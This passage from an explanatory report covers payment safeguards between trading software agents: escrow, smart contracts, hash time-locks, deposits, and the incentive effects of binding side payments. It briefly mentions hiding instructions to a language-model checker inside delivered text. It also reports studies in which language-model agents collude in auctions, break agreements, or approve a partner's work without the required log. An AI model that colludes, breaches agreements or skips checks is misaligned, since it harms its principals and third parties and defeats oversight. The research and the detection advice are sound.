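4. The holder checks the register and pays South. If South has not made the transfer by an agreed date, the holder returns the money to North.

The holder must be honest and still in business when the payment is due. Its fee must also be small enough for the deal. A lawyer who charged $200 would take half the surplus from the berth, but the same fee would be negligible in the sale of a $70 million building.

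In Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's protocol for swapping digital signatures, the third party acts only if somebody cheats or a computer crashes, and either side can force a fair and timely end without the other's help. Such protocols need an item that the third party can supply or take back. Pagnia and colleagues therefore conclude that the owner of an item the third party can take back should send it first. North could thus pay by card before South gives up the berth, since North's bank can reverse the charge for some months.

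A berth also loses its value on a fixed day. Pagnia and colleagues point out that the receiver of such an item can claim it came too late, and nobody can prove otherwise. A port register that records the time of each transfer would show whether the berth was transferred in time.

### A smart contract that holds the money

A smart contract can serve as the escrow holder. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in late November 2026, proposes a standard for such contracts on Ethereum. A client pays for a job, a provider does it, and an evaluator decides whether the provider has delivered. Here, North would be the client, South would be the provider, and the port would ideally be the evaluator.

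| State of the job | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | North has created the job, and the agents are settling the price | North pays in the $700 or cancels |
| Funded | The contract holds the $700 | South reports delivery, or the port rejects the job |
| Submitted | South has reported that it gave up the berth | The port accepts or rejects the report |
| Completed | South has the $700, less any platform fee | Nothing |
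| Rejected or expired | North has its $700 back | Nothing |

The standard has no separate state for a dispute. Once the port has decided, the contract pays out, and a firm that disagrees has to go to court.

South should check who the evaluator is, because the proposal lets the client take that role. If North did so, it could use the berth, reject the job and collect a refund. South should also check the deadline, because anyone can trigger a refund after it passes, even if South has already reported delivery. Suppose the berth is for Friday, the deadline is midnight that day and the port confirms transfers on Monday. North could have the berth and still take its money back over the weekend. South should insist on a deadline ten days later, which would cost North only about 96 cents in lost interest at 5% a year.

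### What a program can check

A smart contract can read only what is on its own blockchain. It can confirm that 700 tokens moved from one address to another. It can check that a file matches a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file but nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. It can also verify some computations if the seller attaches a cryptographic proof that a given program produced a given result.

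In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) bases a broad argument on computations of this kind. One agent hires another, the second submits a proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Xu concludes that the contract can serve as the agreement, the escrow and the court. That is plausible for a calculation, but no such proof can show that South's ship has left the berth.

For that, the contract needs a report from an outside source, which blockchain developers call an oracle. The port could sign a message confirming that the berth now belongs to North. Anyone who controls this message can decide where the $700 goes, so the money is only as safe as the port's computers and staff. The contract could use three reporters and follow the majority. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Adding reporters doesn't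 reduce errors if they all copy the port's website.

Even a check that a program can run may test the wrong thing. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a text on some subject and has the program look for a set of keywords. A seller who has seen the check can string the keywords together and get paid. A language model would judge the text better, but a seller could hide instructions to the model in the text. Automatic escrow is therefore safest for jobs where passing the check is the same as doing the job, such as a token transfer.

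### Swapping tokens with a secret and two deadlines

If both items are tokens on one blockchain, a single transaction can move both or neither. Tokens on different blockchains need a hash time-lock, which pairs a secret with two deadlines. For example, the port might record berth rights as tokens on its own blockchain, while North has USDC on Base.

1. North picks a secret number and computes its hash.
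2. North locks 700 USDC in a contract on Base and tells South the hash. South can take the USDC by presenting the secret within 48 hours. After that, North can take it back.
3. South locks the berth token in a contract on the port's blockchain, under the same hash. North can take it by presenting the secret within 24 hours. After that, South can take it back.
4. North presents the secret and takes the berth. The secret is now public.
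5. South copies the secret and takes the USDC.

If North never presents the secret, both firms recover what they locked. The deadlines have to differ so that South still has a day to collect its money if North waits until the last second to take the berth. If both deadlines were 24 hours, North could take the berth just before the limit and reclaim the USDC just after it.

The two blockchains are the third party required by the impossibility theorem. North could end up with both items if Base stopped working for more than a day at the wrong moment, or South's agent was offline.

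North also has up to a day to back out while South has to wait, which matters when prices move. If South had locked $700 of bitcoin instead of a berth, North could wait and complete the swap only if bitcoin rose. By a standard approximation for option prices, that choice is worth about $7 at an annual volatility of 50%. South should ask for shorter deadlines or a slightly better price.

### Deposits from both sides

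Deposits make cheating expensive. Let G be what a party gains by cheating, D the deposit it loses if caught, and q the chance that it is caught. Cheating brings in G − q·D on average, so it does not pay if

q·D > G

When detection is certain, the deposit has to exceed the gain. If North pays in advance, South can gain $500 by keeping the berth. A $700 deposit deters this if the chance of detection is above 71%. If another firm offers South $1,200 for the same day, the deposit is too small even when detection is certain.

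Locking up capital for a few days is cheap. In a scheme that Oettler, in *Idea*, sets out for a university course, the buyer locks twice the price and the seller locks the price. North would lock $1,400, half of it as payment and half as a deposit, and South would lock $700. At 5% a year, three days cost North

1,400 × 0.05 × 3/365 ≈ $0.58

and cost South 29 cents. A year would cost North $70. A firm with only $1,000 could not take part at all, although it could afford the berth.

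The rule for disagreements matters more than the interest. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller’s Dilemma*, describe an earlier system, BitHalo, that releases the deposits only if both sides confirm that the trade succeeded. If a contract applied that rule to all $2,100 and destroyed the money otherwise, the results would be these, assuming that South always confirms:

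| What happens | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| South gives up the berth and North confirms | Gains $200 | Gains $200 |
| South gives up the berth and North refuses | Loses $500 | Loses $1,200 |
| South keeps the berth and North confirms anyway | Loses $700 | Gains $700 |
| South keeps the berth and North refuses | Loses $1,400 | Loses $700 |

North does better by confirming after an honest delivery, but also when South has cheated, because confirming at least recovers its deposit. If South expects this, it will keep the berth and gain $700 instead of $200. A larger deposit from North only gives North more reason to confirm. North could bind its agent to refuse whenever South cheats, though such commitments carry their own dangers.

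Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari have the contract check the product, so it doesn't have to rely on either party's word. The seller publishes a hash of the product, both sides lock deposits, and the seller sends the product in encrypted form. If the buyer complains, the contract decrypts the evidence and compares its hash with the published one. If the seller sent the wrong product, it loses its deposit and the buyer gets everything back. If the complaint was false, the buyer loses its deposit and the seller receives the price. The method also works for some physical goods, because the product can be the key to a locked box. For the berth, the port could issue a transfer code and vouch for its hash.

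They conclude that with any deposits above zero, rational parties will deal honestly. However, their analysis seems to leave out the possibility that South sends an unreadable file. North would then have no evidence that the contract can use, so it would lose both its payment and its deposit by complaining, but only its payment by accepting the file. A North that cares only about money would accept, and South would collect $700 for nothing. To address this, the contract could require South to post the encrypted code on the blockchain, where the contract can read it. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari do acknowledge another gap in the design, which is that all the money stays locked permanently if the buyer never responds.

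When no program can check the goods, a person can decide who loses the deposit. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* proposes that the parties wager on which of them can convince an arbiter, and proves that honesty is secure, in a strong sense, exactly when the arbiter is biased towards honest parties. Suppose the arbiter believes a false complaint one time in five. If North lied, it would win back its $700 one time in five and lose its wager the other four, so any wager above $175 would deter it.

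### Instalments

Paying in steps limits what either side can steal. If North pays for a 24-hour berth one hour at a time, it has only about $29 at risk, and South's deposit needs to cover only one hour.

Without a deposit, South has no reason to provide the final hour once it has the final $29. North can foresee this and refuse to pay for that hour, which leaves South with no reason to provide the one before. In theory, the same reasoning extends back to the first hour, and no trade takes place. In practice, two firms that might deal again will probably not reason this way, and even a small deposit removes the temptation to withhold the last hour.

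Instalments also fail when part of the item is useless without the rest. If a ship needs all 24 hours to unload, then after 20 hours South could demand far more than $29 for the next one. Computing time suits instalments much better, because a seller can deliver it by the hour and most jobs can save their progress.

For very small steps, the agents can use a payment channel. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the buyer first locks a sum, such as $100, on a blockchain. For each payment, the two sides sign a new division of that sum, such as $90 and $10, without sending it to the blockchain. They pay a network fee only to open and close the channel. If one side tries to close it with an old division, the other has a set time to submit a newer one.

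### Tying payment to the work

A payment channel records how much money each party has, but not whether the seller has done the work. Zhang and colleagues find this gap throughout blockchain payments between agents. In some systems, payment only triggers the service. In others, an insurer or arbiter reviews the result afterwards. In the strictest designs, neither payment nor delivery can finish without the other.

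Li and colleagues propose a strict design, A402, as an alternative to x402, which leaves both sides exposed. A402 uses trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner supposedly cannot read or alter. If North's agent buys a calculation from South's server, the exchange goes as follows:

1. North locks money in a channel. A program called the vault, which also runs on trusted hardware, manages the channel for North.
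2. The vault sends the request and sets the price aside.
3. South's program does the calculation inside trusted hardware and encrypts the result with a new secret. It returns the encrypted result and a partial signature that only the secret can complete.
4. The vault checks the partial signature and signs a payment that South can collect only by revealing the secret.
5. South reveals the secret, either to the vault or on the blockchain. The vault uses it to decrypt the result for North.

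South cannot collect the money without giving North the means to read the result. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second, with a delay of about a third of a second. The network fees do not grow with the number of requests.

The trusted hardware and its manufacturer now serve as the third party. Li and colleagues assume that the hardware works, and they exclude attacks that infer its secrets from side effects such as timing. That is a large assumption, since researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware in the laboratory. A402 also guarantees only that South ran the agreed program, so North still pays if the program produces a bad forecast. And A402 could not protect a payment for a berth, because providing a berth is not a computation that the hardware can run.

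### Reputation and the agent registries

A party that expects more business has a reason to be honest even without escrow. Suppose South earns $200 from each berth sale to North, could gain $500 by cheating once, and would then lose all further sales. If p is the chance that each sale leads to another, South's expected future earnings are 200·p/(1 − p), which exceeds $500 only if p is above about 71%. Strangers have no past dealings with each other, so they have to judge reputation from other people's experience.

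*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public blockchain registries for this purpose. One gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback about it, and the third records independent checks of its work. The identity and feedback contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026, but according to *AgentValve* (2026), ERC-8004 was still only a proposed standard in October.

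*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) counted more than 170,000 agents in the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The study found no working version of the registry for independent checks, the one a buyer making a large payment would most want.

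The feedback is easy to fake. An agent's owner isn't allowed to rate it, but can do so from a new address. Posting a hundred typical reviews on Base would cost about 27 cents, far less than the $700 that a dishonest seller could take. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated fakes. Without those reviewers, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have no feedback left.

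The registry also accepts almost any number as a score, so one review can ruin an honest agent's average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one more score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Reviewers also use different scales. Under the tag "review", some scores run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

*AgentValve* reports that over 98% of the feedback includes neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Proof of payment would help, but someone can manufacture it by paying their own wallets, as the self-payments on x402 showed. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a swindler might buy an agent with a good record. North's agent should give weight only to feedback from firms North already knows and ignore the average score.

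### Refusals, disputes and faulty code

Under ERC-8183, a satisfied client cannot release the money unless it is also the evaluator. A commenter in the proposal's discussion thread objected that this makes ordinary deals slower and less private. One alternative is a wallet with three keys, held by North, South and a mediator, that pays out when any two sign. North and South can settle at once if they agree. If North refuses to sign after using the berth, South and the mediator can release the money. The mediator cannot take the money alone, but it could with the help of one of the firms.

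The parties should also decide what happens if somebody stays silent. If silence leads to a refund, North has a reason to stall, and if it leads to payment, South has a reason to make a false report and hope that nobody objects. For the berth, a sensible rule would pay South one day after the port confirms the transfer, unless North has objected by then, and refund North if the port still hasn't confirmed it a week after the berth date.

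Faulty code can block a deal that nobody disputes. ERC-8183 lets the client attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A hook that fails can block every step until the deadline, when the client gets its money back. The refund protects North from its own mistakes, but North could also choose a hook that prevents South from being paid. South should refuse any hook that it has not checked or that North can change later.

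Clients can lose money to hooks as well. In one of the proposal's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange tokens, and the hook passes the client's capital to that agent as soon as the job is funded. If the agent then does nothing, the refund covers only its service fee. A larger failure happened in practice in 2017, when a user accidentally destroyed code shared by many wallets made by the company Parity, which froze about $150 million of ether. For a payment of $700, a simple contract that many people have already used is safer than one written just for that payment.

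The last resort is a court. Pagnia and colleagues call an exchange weakly fair if an honest party can at least prove afterwards that it kept to the protocol. The agents should therefore keep the signed offer, the principal's authorization, the payment record and the port's confirmation. Gong argues that such records need to show who authorized an action, under what limits, and whether the service arrived. But a lawsuit over $700 would usually cost more than it could recover, especially abroad, so small payments need protection before anyone acts.

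### Which methods work for each medium

| Medium | Methods that work | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary money | Bank or lawyer escrow, instalments, or a card payment that the bank can reverse | The fee, and a holder that cannot tell whether South delivered |
| Stablecoins | Contract escrow with an independent evaluator, a three-key wallet, or a payment channel for small sums | Faulty code, a false outside report, or a freeze by the issuer |
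| Bitcoin and other volatile tokens | Hash time-locks for swaps with other tokens, or very short escrow | The price moves while the tokens are locked |
| Compute credits | Hourly instalments backed by a deposit in money | The provider forbids transfer or has no machines free |
| Land and other registered assets | A lawyer or registry that exchanges the title for the money | A defect in the title, or an official who refuses the transfer |
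| Territory | Same-day exchange, as in the Danish sale of 1917, or instalments that stop if either side breaks the agreement | No court can compel a state to perform |

For a longer escrow, firms that want to pay in bitcoin could lock a stablecoin and convert it after release.

With compute credits, South can check delivery itself by running its jobs. North could put $700 into escrow before South gives up the berth and get back $2 for every hour it supplies. If North's machines fail after 200 hours, South receives the remaining $300. An independent party should read the usage records, because South would gain by denying the hours had arrived. If the provider does not allow North to transfer its credits, the credits themselves cannot go into escrow, so this deposit would be South's only real protection.

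Deposits between states have a long history. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari cite Julius Caesar's account of the Belgae, tribes that gave one another hostages when they allied against Rome. Money held by a neutral country could serve the same purpose today if both states trusted that country to release it.

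## Checking what binding payments do to the agents' incentives

Even when two principals value a medium linearly and deliver it reliably, their agents' ability to promise payments can leave them worse off. An agent that can bind itself to pay can use the promise to change what the other agent will do, and it may never have to pay.

### A promise to pay 20

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* illustrates the problem with Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose instead that a ship from each firm approaches a narrow channel, from opposite ends, and each agent decides whether its ship waits or goes. The payoffs are these, with North's first:

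| | South waits | South goes |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| North goes | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when North waits and South goes. Before the ships arrive, North's agent makes a binding promise to pay South 20 if that happens. Waiting while South goes would now leave North with 1 − 20 = −19, which is worse than a collision. North therefore does better by going, whatever South does, so South's best reply is to wait. North never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, South gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls to 2.

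Any promise above 11 has the same effect. A reliable medium makes this tactic work better, because a payment that North could avoid would not commit it to anything. If both agents make such a promise at the same time, going becomes the better choice for both, and each loses 10 in the collision.

If South has time to reply, it can defend itself by promising to hand the 20 back in the same case, which restores the original payoffs. Requiring agents to put whatever they promise into escrow also helps, since an agent with a spending limit of 11 could not promise 20.

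### When both agents can make promises

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version published 2005) works out when promises like these do harm. In its model, the players first announce binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on what everyone does, then play the game with the resulting payoffs. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and making a contract costs nothing.

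One of their examples is a public good, such as a dredged channel. Suppose each firm can pay for one stage of dredging at a cost of 5. The first stage is worth 4 to each firm and the second is worth 3. If both firms pay, each gains 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one pays, it loses 1 and the other gains 4, so without promises neither pays.

If each firm promises to pay the other 2 for funding the other's share, neither gains by holding back, and both can dredge. But North can do better by instead offering South slightly more than 1 for each stage, whichever firm pays for it, while South's promise of 2 still stands. North then does best by paying for no dredging, and South by paying for one stage. North ends up with almost 3 and South with barely more than 0, for a total of 3 when it could have been 4.

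Jackson and Wilkie derive a test from each party's solo payoff, which is roughly the most it could secure if only that party could make promises. In the dredging game, North could pay South just over 1 to dredge alone and keep almost 3 of its own gain of 4. South could do the same, so each firm's solo payoff is about 3. With two players, a settled outcome must give each at least its solo payoff, and no outcome in this game can give both firms 3. An operator who knows the payoffs can therefore check whether the two solo payoffs add up to more than the best possible total. If they do, unrestricted promises will not reliably lead to the best outcome.

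The result depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose each firm gets 3 if both dredge and 1 if neither does. If only one dredges, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each firm's solo payoff is still 3, but dredging together now gives each firm that amount, so cooperation can survive.

A third party also helps. With only two players, South can cancel North's promise by offering the money back. With three, North can promise to pay each of the other two a large sum M if it misbehaves. Either of them would have to return 2M to cancel the promise while receiving only M, so North can commit itself to behaving well. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. The third party needs no stake in the game, so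 an escrow holder could fill the role. But the original equilibria remain, including the bad ones, so the agents may still settle on a poor outcome.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that in two-player games, letting players take turns making promises supports more efficient outcomes of a certain kind than simultaneous promises do. Jackson and Wilkie had expected taking turns to change little.

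### Small promises over many rounds

One remedy is to let both agents see all the promises and then vote on whether to keep them. If either objects, every promise lapses. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* calls this unrealistic in general, because players cannot usually cancel each other's binding contracts. It seems more practical for software agents on a platform that enforces only contracts both sides have signed, provided the agents cannot make promises elsewhere.

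The paper's own remedy limits the size of each promise. Suppose two firms, North and South, must choose between an old timetable and a new one. If both keep the old one, each gets 0, and if they choose different timetables, each loses 2. If both switch, North gains 10 and South loses 3, so South will not switch without compensation. But if North may promise any sum at once, it has no reason to offer more than the minimum. A promise of 1 makes switching as good for South as being the only firm on the old timetable, so South could end up with −2, worse than if neither firm had switched.

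With a cap of 1 per round, the agents can proceed as follows:

1. North promises South 1 if both switch. The payoffs from switching become 9 and −2.
2. Both agents see the promise and vote on whether to continue. They go on only if both agree.
3. North adds another promise of 1 in each round, so the payoffs become (8, −1), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and finally (4, 3).
4. After six promises the agents stop, and both firms switch.

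If either agent departs from the plan, both stop immediately and keep the old timetable, which gives each of them 0. The cap makes this threat credible because a firm that leaves the old timetable on its own loses 2, and promises of at most 1 in a single round cannot make up for that loss.

The general theorem applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. Let W be the highest total payoff in the game, and let uᵢ be what player i gets in some equilibrium without promises. Choose any division of W such that

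x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = W, with xᵢ > uᵢ for every player

Then there is a cap small enough for the players to reach exactly that division without any of them ever having a reason to deviate. The original equilibrium must also be non-degenerate, which roughly means that a small change in the payoffs leaves a similar equilibrium in place. Suppose North and South each earn 5 from an arrangement, but North would also earn 5 by breaking it. However small the cap, North could promise to destroy a little of its own money if both keep to the arrangement. North would then have a reason to break it, and in the paper's example, North ends up with 9 and South with 2.

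The theorem has limits that matter in practice:

- Every player must know everyone's payoffs, but agents that bargain usually hide their reservation prices.
- The paper gives no practical formula for the right cap, and halving the cap roughly doubles the number of rounds.
- The good outcome is only one of several possible equilibria. In the timetable example, North could stop after four promises, at (6, 1). South's threat to keep the old timetable would then cost South 1, so North might not believe it.

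This method requires that the agents can divide the medium into small units and see each promise before they vote, and that nobody can withdraw a promise later. A stablecoin in a smart contract can meet all three requirements. So can ordinary money if a trusted operator records and enforces the promises, but a plot of land usually can't because it is hard to divide. The cap must also cover every medium the agents can use, because a limit of 1 on this blockchain achieves nothing if North can promise 20 on another.

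### Agents that learn to pay each other

Many bidding programs try different bids and gradually favor those that have worked well, rather than reasoning about a whole game in this way. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study what happens when users let such programs pay one another. Each user sets a fixed rule for what its agent pays after each outcome. The agents then play many rounds, and in the long run each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that turned out best.

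In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learn to defect and each user gets 1/3. If North's agent defects while South's cooperates, North gets 2 and South gets 0. North therefore has its agent pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever South's agent cooperates. South's agent learns to cooperate, and the total rises from 2/3 to 2. North keeps about 1.67, so almost all the gain goes to the user who pays.

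Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a wide range of games, at least one user gains by starting to pay. In a two-player game, neither user is worse off once both have settled on their best payment rules, and in many cases both are better off. Neither is worse off because either can cancel the other's payments by sending them back, which is also how South can answer the promise of 20.

A third party has no such protection. Suppose the port repeatedly sells a berth by second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The berth is worth $900 to North and $500 to South, so if both bid honestly, North wins and pays $500. But North can have its agent pay South's agent $1 for each bid of zero. North also promises South a huge sum if North's agent ever bids anything but $900, which keeps North's agent bidding $900. South's agent learns to bid zero, and North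 wins the berth and pays the port nothing.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If only North pays, its best offer is $250, half of South's value, whenever South bids zero. The formulas in the paper give these average results once the agents have learned:

| Auction | Port receives | North gains | South gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, honest bids | $500 | $400 | $0 |
| Second-price, with payments | $0 | $899 | $1 |
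| First-price, no payments | $500 | $400 | $0 |
| First-price, with payments | $101 | $469 | $250 |

The total in the last row is $820 instead of $900 because South sometimes wins a berth that North values more. The programs' bids closely matched the theory in simulations of 100,000 first-price auctions.

Kolumbus and colleagues show that bidders in a second-price auction can sustain an outcome with almost no revenue for the seller, but not that they always will. They prove a stronger result for a first-price auction with two bidders, where every equilibrium with payments lowers the seller's revenue. Both results concern agents that learn over many rounds, so they provide little evidence about a single berth sale.

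Sellers have few simple defences against collusion. Most auction designs that resist it assume some limit on it, such as a maximum number of colluding bidders. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) addresses the hardest case, in which colluding bidders act as one and exchange payments freely. Its design gives the seller information beyond the bids.

### When a side payment is a cartel

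North can buy the berth from South in an ordinary sale if the port allows it, but paying South not to bid for the berth is bid rigging. Bid rigging and dividing up customers are both crimes in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. In the European Union, they can bring fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

Using software is no defence for people who agreed to collude. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to using pricing algorithms to fix prices with competitors. Responsibility is less clear when agents collude without any person having agreed to it. Kolumbus and colleagues warn that agents with their own money might pay each other whenever this serves their objectives. Trading programs on blockchains already pay to have their transactions processed first, which allows some strategies that would be illegal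 in traditional markets.

A cartel may also work without making any payments, so an investigator who looks only at completed payments could miss it. Jackson and Wilkie describe two sellers that compete on price. Each promises that if it undercuts the monopoly price, it will pay its rival half of the monopoly profit. Neither then gains by undercutting, so both charge the monopoly price and no money changes hands.

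### Kickbacks to the agent or its operator

A kickback is a payment that goes to the negotiator instead of the principal. In an earlier example, North offered South's agent $50 to accept $550 for the berth instead of $700. The agent may have no use for money, but the company that operates it does. An operator that took $50 per deal could steer all its customers' agents towards North.

An agent's instructions affect how easily a kickback can sway it. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) studies artificial agents that put an assigned goal ahead of any payment. No sum will make such an agent give up its goal, but money can influence its choice between outcomes that satisfy the goal equally well. A kickback could persuade South's agent to accept $550 for the berth if its only goal is to sell by Friday, but not if its goal is to sell for at least $650.

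The other side might be able to influence an agent without paying. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) examines agents that take instructions from a principal while a counterparty presses them for information or concessions. *Loyal Agents* (2026) covers opposing parties that manipulate an agent into harming its own principal. This research is about pressure and persuasion, so it is only indirect evidence of how agents would respond to bribes.

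The law already covers kickbacks to people and firms. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 applies to private business as well as officials, and a company can be liable for failing to prevent bribery by those acting for it. Many US states make commercial bribery a crime. These laws fit a payment to the operator better than a payment to a wallet that only the agent controls, because the agent is not a legal person.

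A principal may also be able to recover the money. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court heard a case about a firm that had negotiated the purchase of a hotel in Monte Carlo for a group of investors while taking a €10 million commission from the seller. The investors had not properly consented to the commission, and the court held that it belonged to them. To prevent the problem, South should name the account for the payment before the agents negotiate, and forbid its operator to accept anything from North.

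### What happened when agents could make contracts

Experiments on binding transfers began with agents that learned by trial and error. In 2023, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let such agents propose contracts that moved rewards between them and took effect only if the others accepted. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note that some contracts of this kind can rule out wasteful equilibria but may divide the gains unequally.

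Tewolde and colleagues then tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on four games in which each player gains by defecting. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract applied if everyone accepted it. The researchers scored the results from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
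|---|---|
| No arrangement | 0.07 |
| Reputation with changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best on average, but the models did not benefit equally. A version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. In a simulation where users switched to the more successful models, the average score under contracts rose to almost 1. The models knew all the payoffs and played for points they could transfer without loss, so these results show what contracts can do under favorable conditions.

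*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task. Two copies of the same model cross a board of colored squares, paying a chip of the right color to enter each square. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left. On half of the 80 boards, one player can finish alone and the other needs its help. In one version, the players can promise each other up to 20 of their finishing points, and a program enforces the promise, so a player that needs help can pay for it with points it will earn only by finishing. The models did poorly on the unequal boards without contracts, and Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better cooperation than ordinary trading.

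Agents behave differently when nothing binds them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. The models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs. Instructions or incentives against cheating cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. These games are too different from those of Tewolde and colleagues to compare directly, but the breach rates are a good reason not to rely on an agent's unsecured promise.

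Agents can also cooperate against someone else. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure to make more profit made it earlier and stronger.

### Signs of trouble

The operator should keep a record of every promise as well as every payment, because some of the most harmful promises never lead to a payment. These patterns call for a closer look:

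| Possible problem | Sign in the records |
|---|---|
| A promise meant to force the other side's hand | The sum is far larger than anything at stake, and it falls due only in an outcome the promiser wants to avoid |
| A race to commit | Both agents make large promises before either has had time to reply |
| A bad deal for one side | A principal ends up with less than it would have had without any promises |
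| Bid rigging | Money goes to bidders that lose or bid almost nothing, and the seller's revenue falls although the number of bidders has not |
| A price cartel | Competitors promise to pay each other if they cut their prices |
| A kickback | The operator receives money from the other side, or the agent gets worse prices from one counterparty than from similar ones |

None of these signs is proof, since a low price may only mean that the seller was in a hurry. To check for a kickback, South could give the same instructions to a fresh agent from another operator and compare the prices. One sale at $550 would prove little, but if the usual agent got $150 less than the fresh one in dozens of sales to North, South should investigate. To check whether promises themselves do harm, an operator can simulate the same negotiation with and without them and compare what each principal gets.

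Asking the agents specific questions can also help. In an experiment from *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents were supposed to see a partner's complete log before accepting its work. Agents with a history of collusion accepted the work without the log in 50 of 60 cases, and fresh agents did so in 5 of 60. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, every agent told the truth. An auditor should ask what evidence an agent received as well as whether it approved the work, and should check the answer against the message records in case other agents are less honest.
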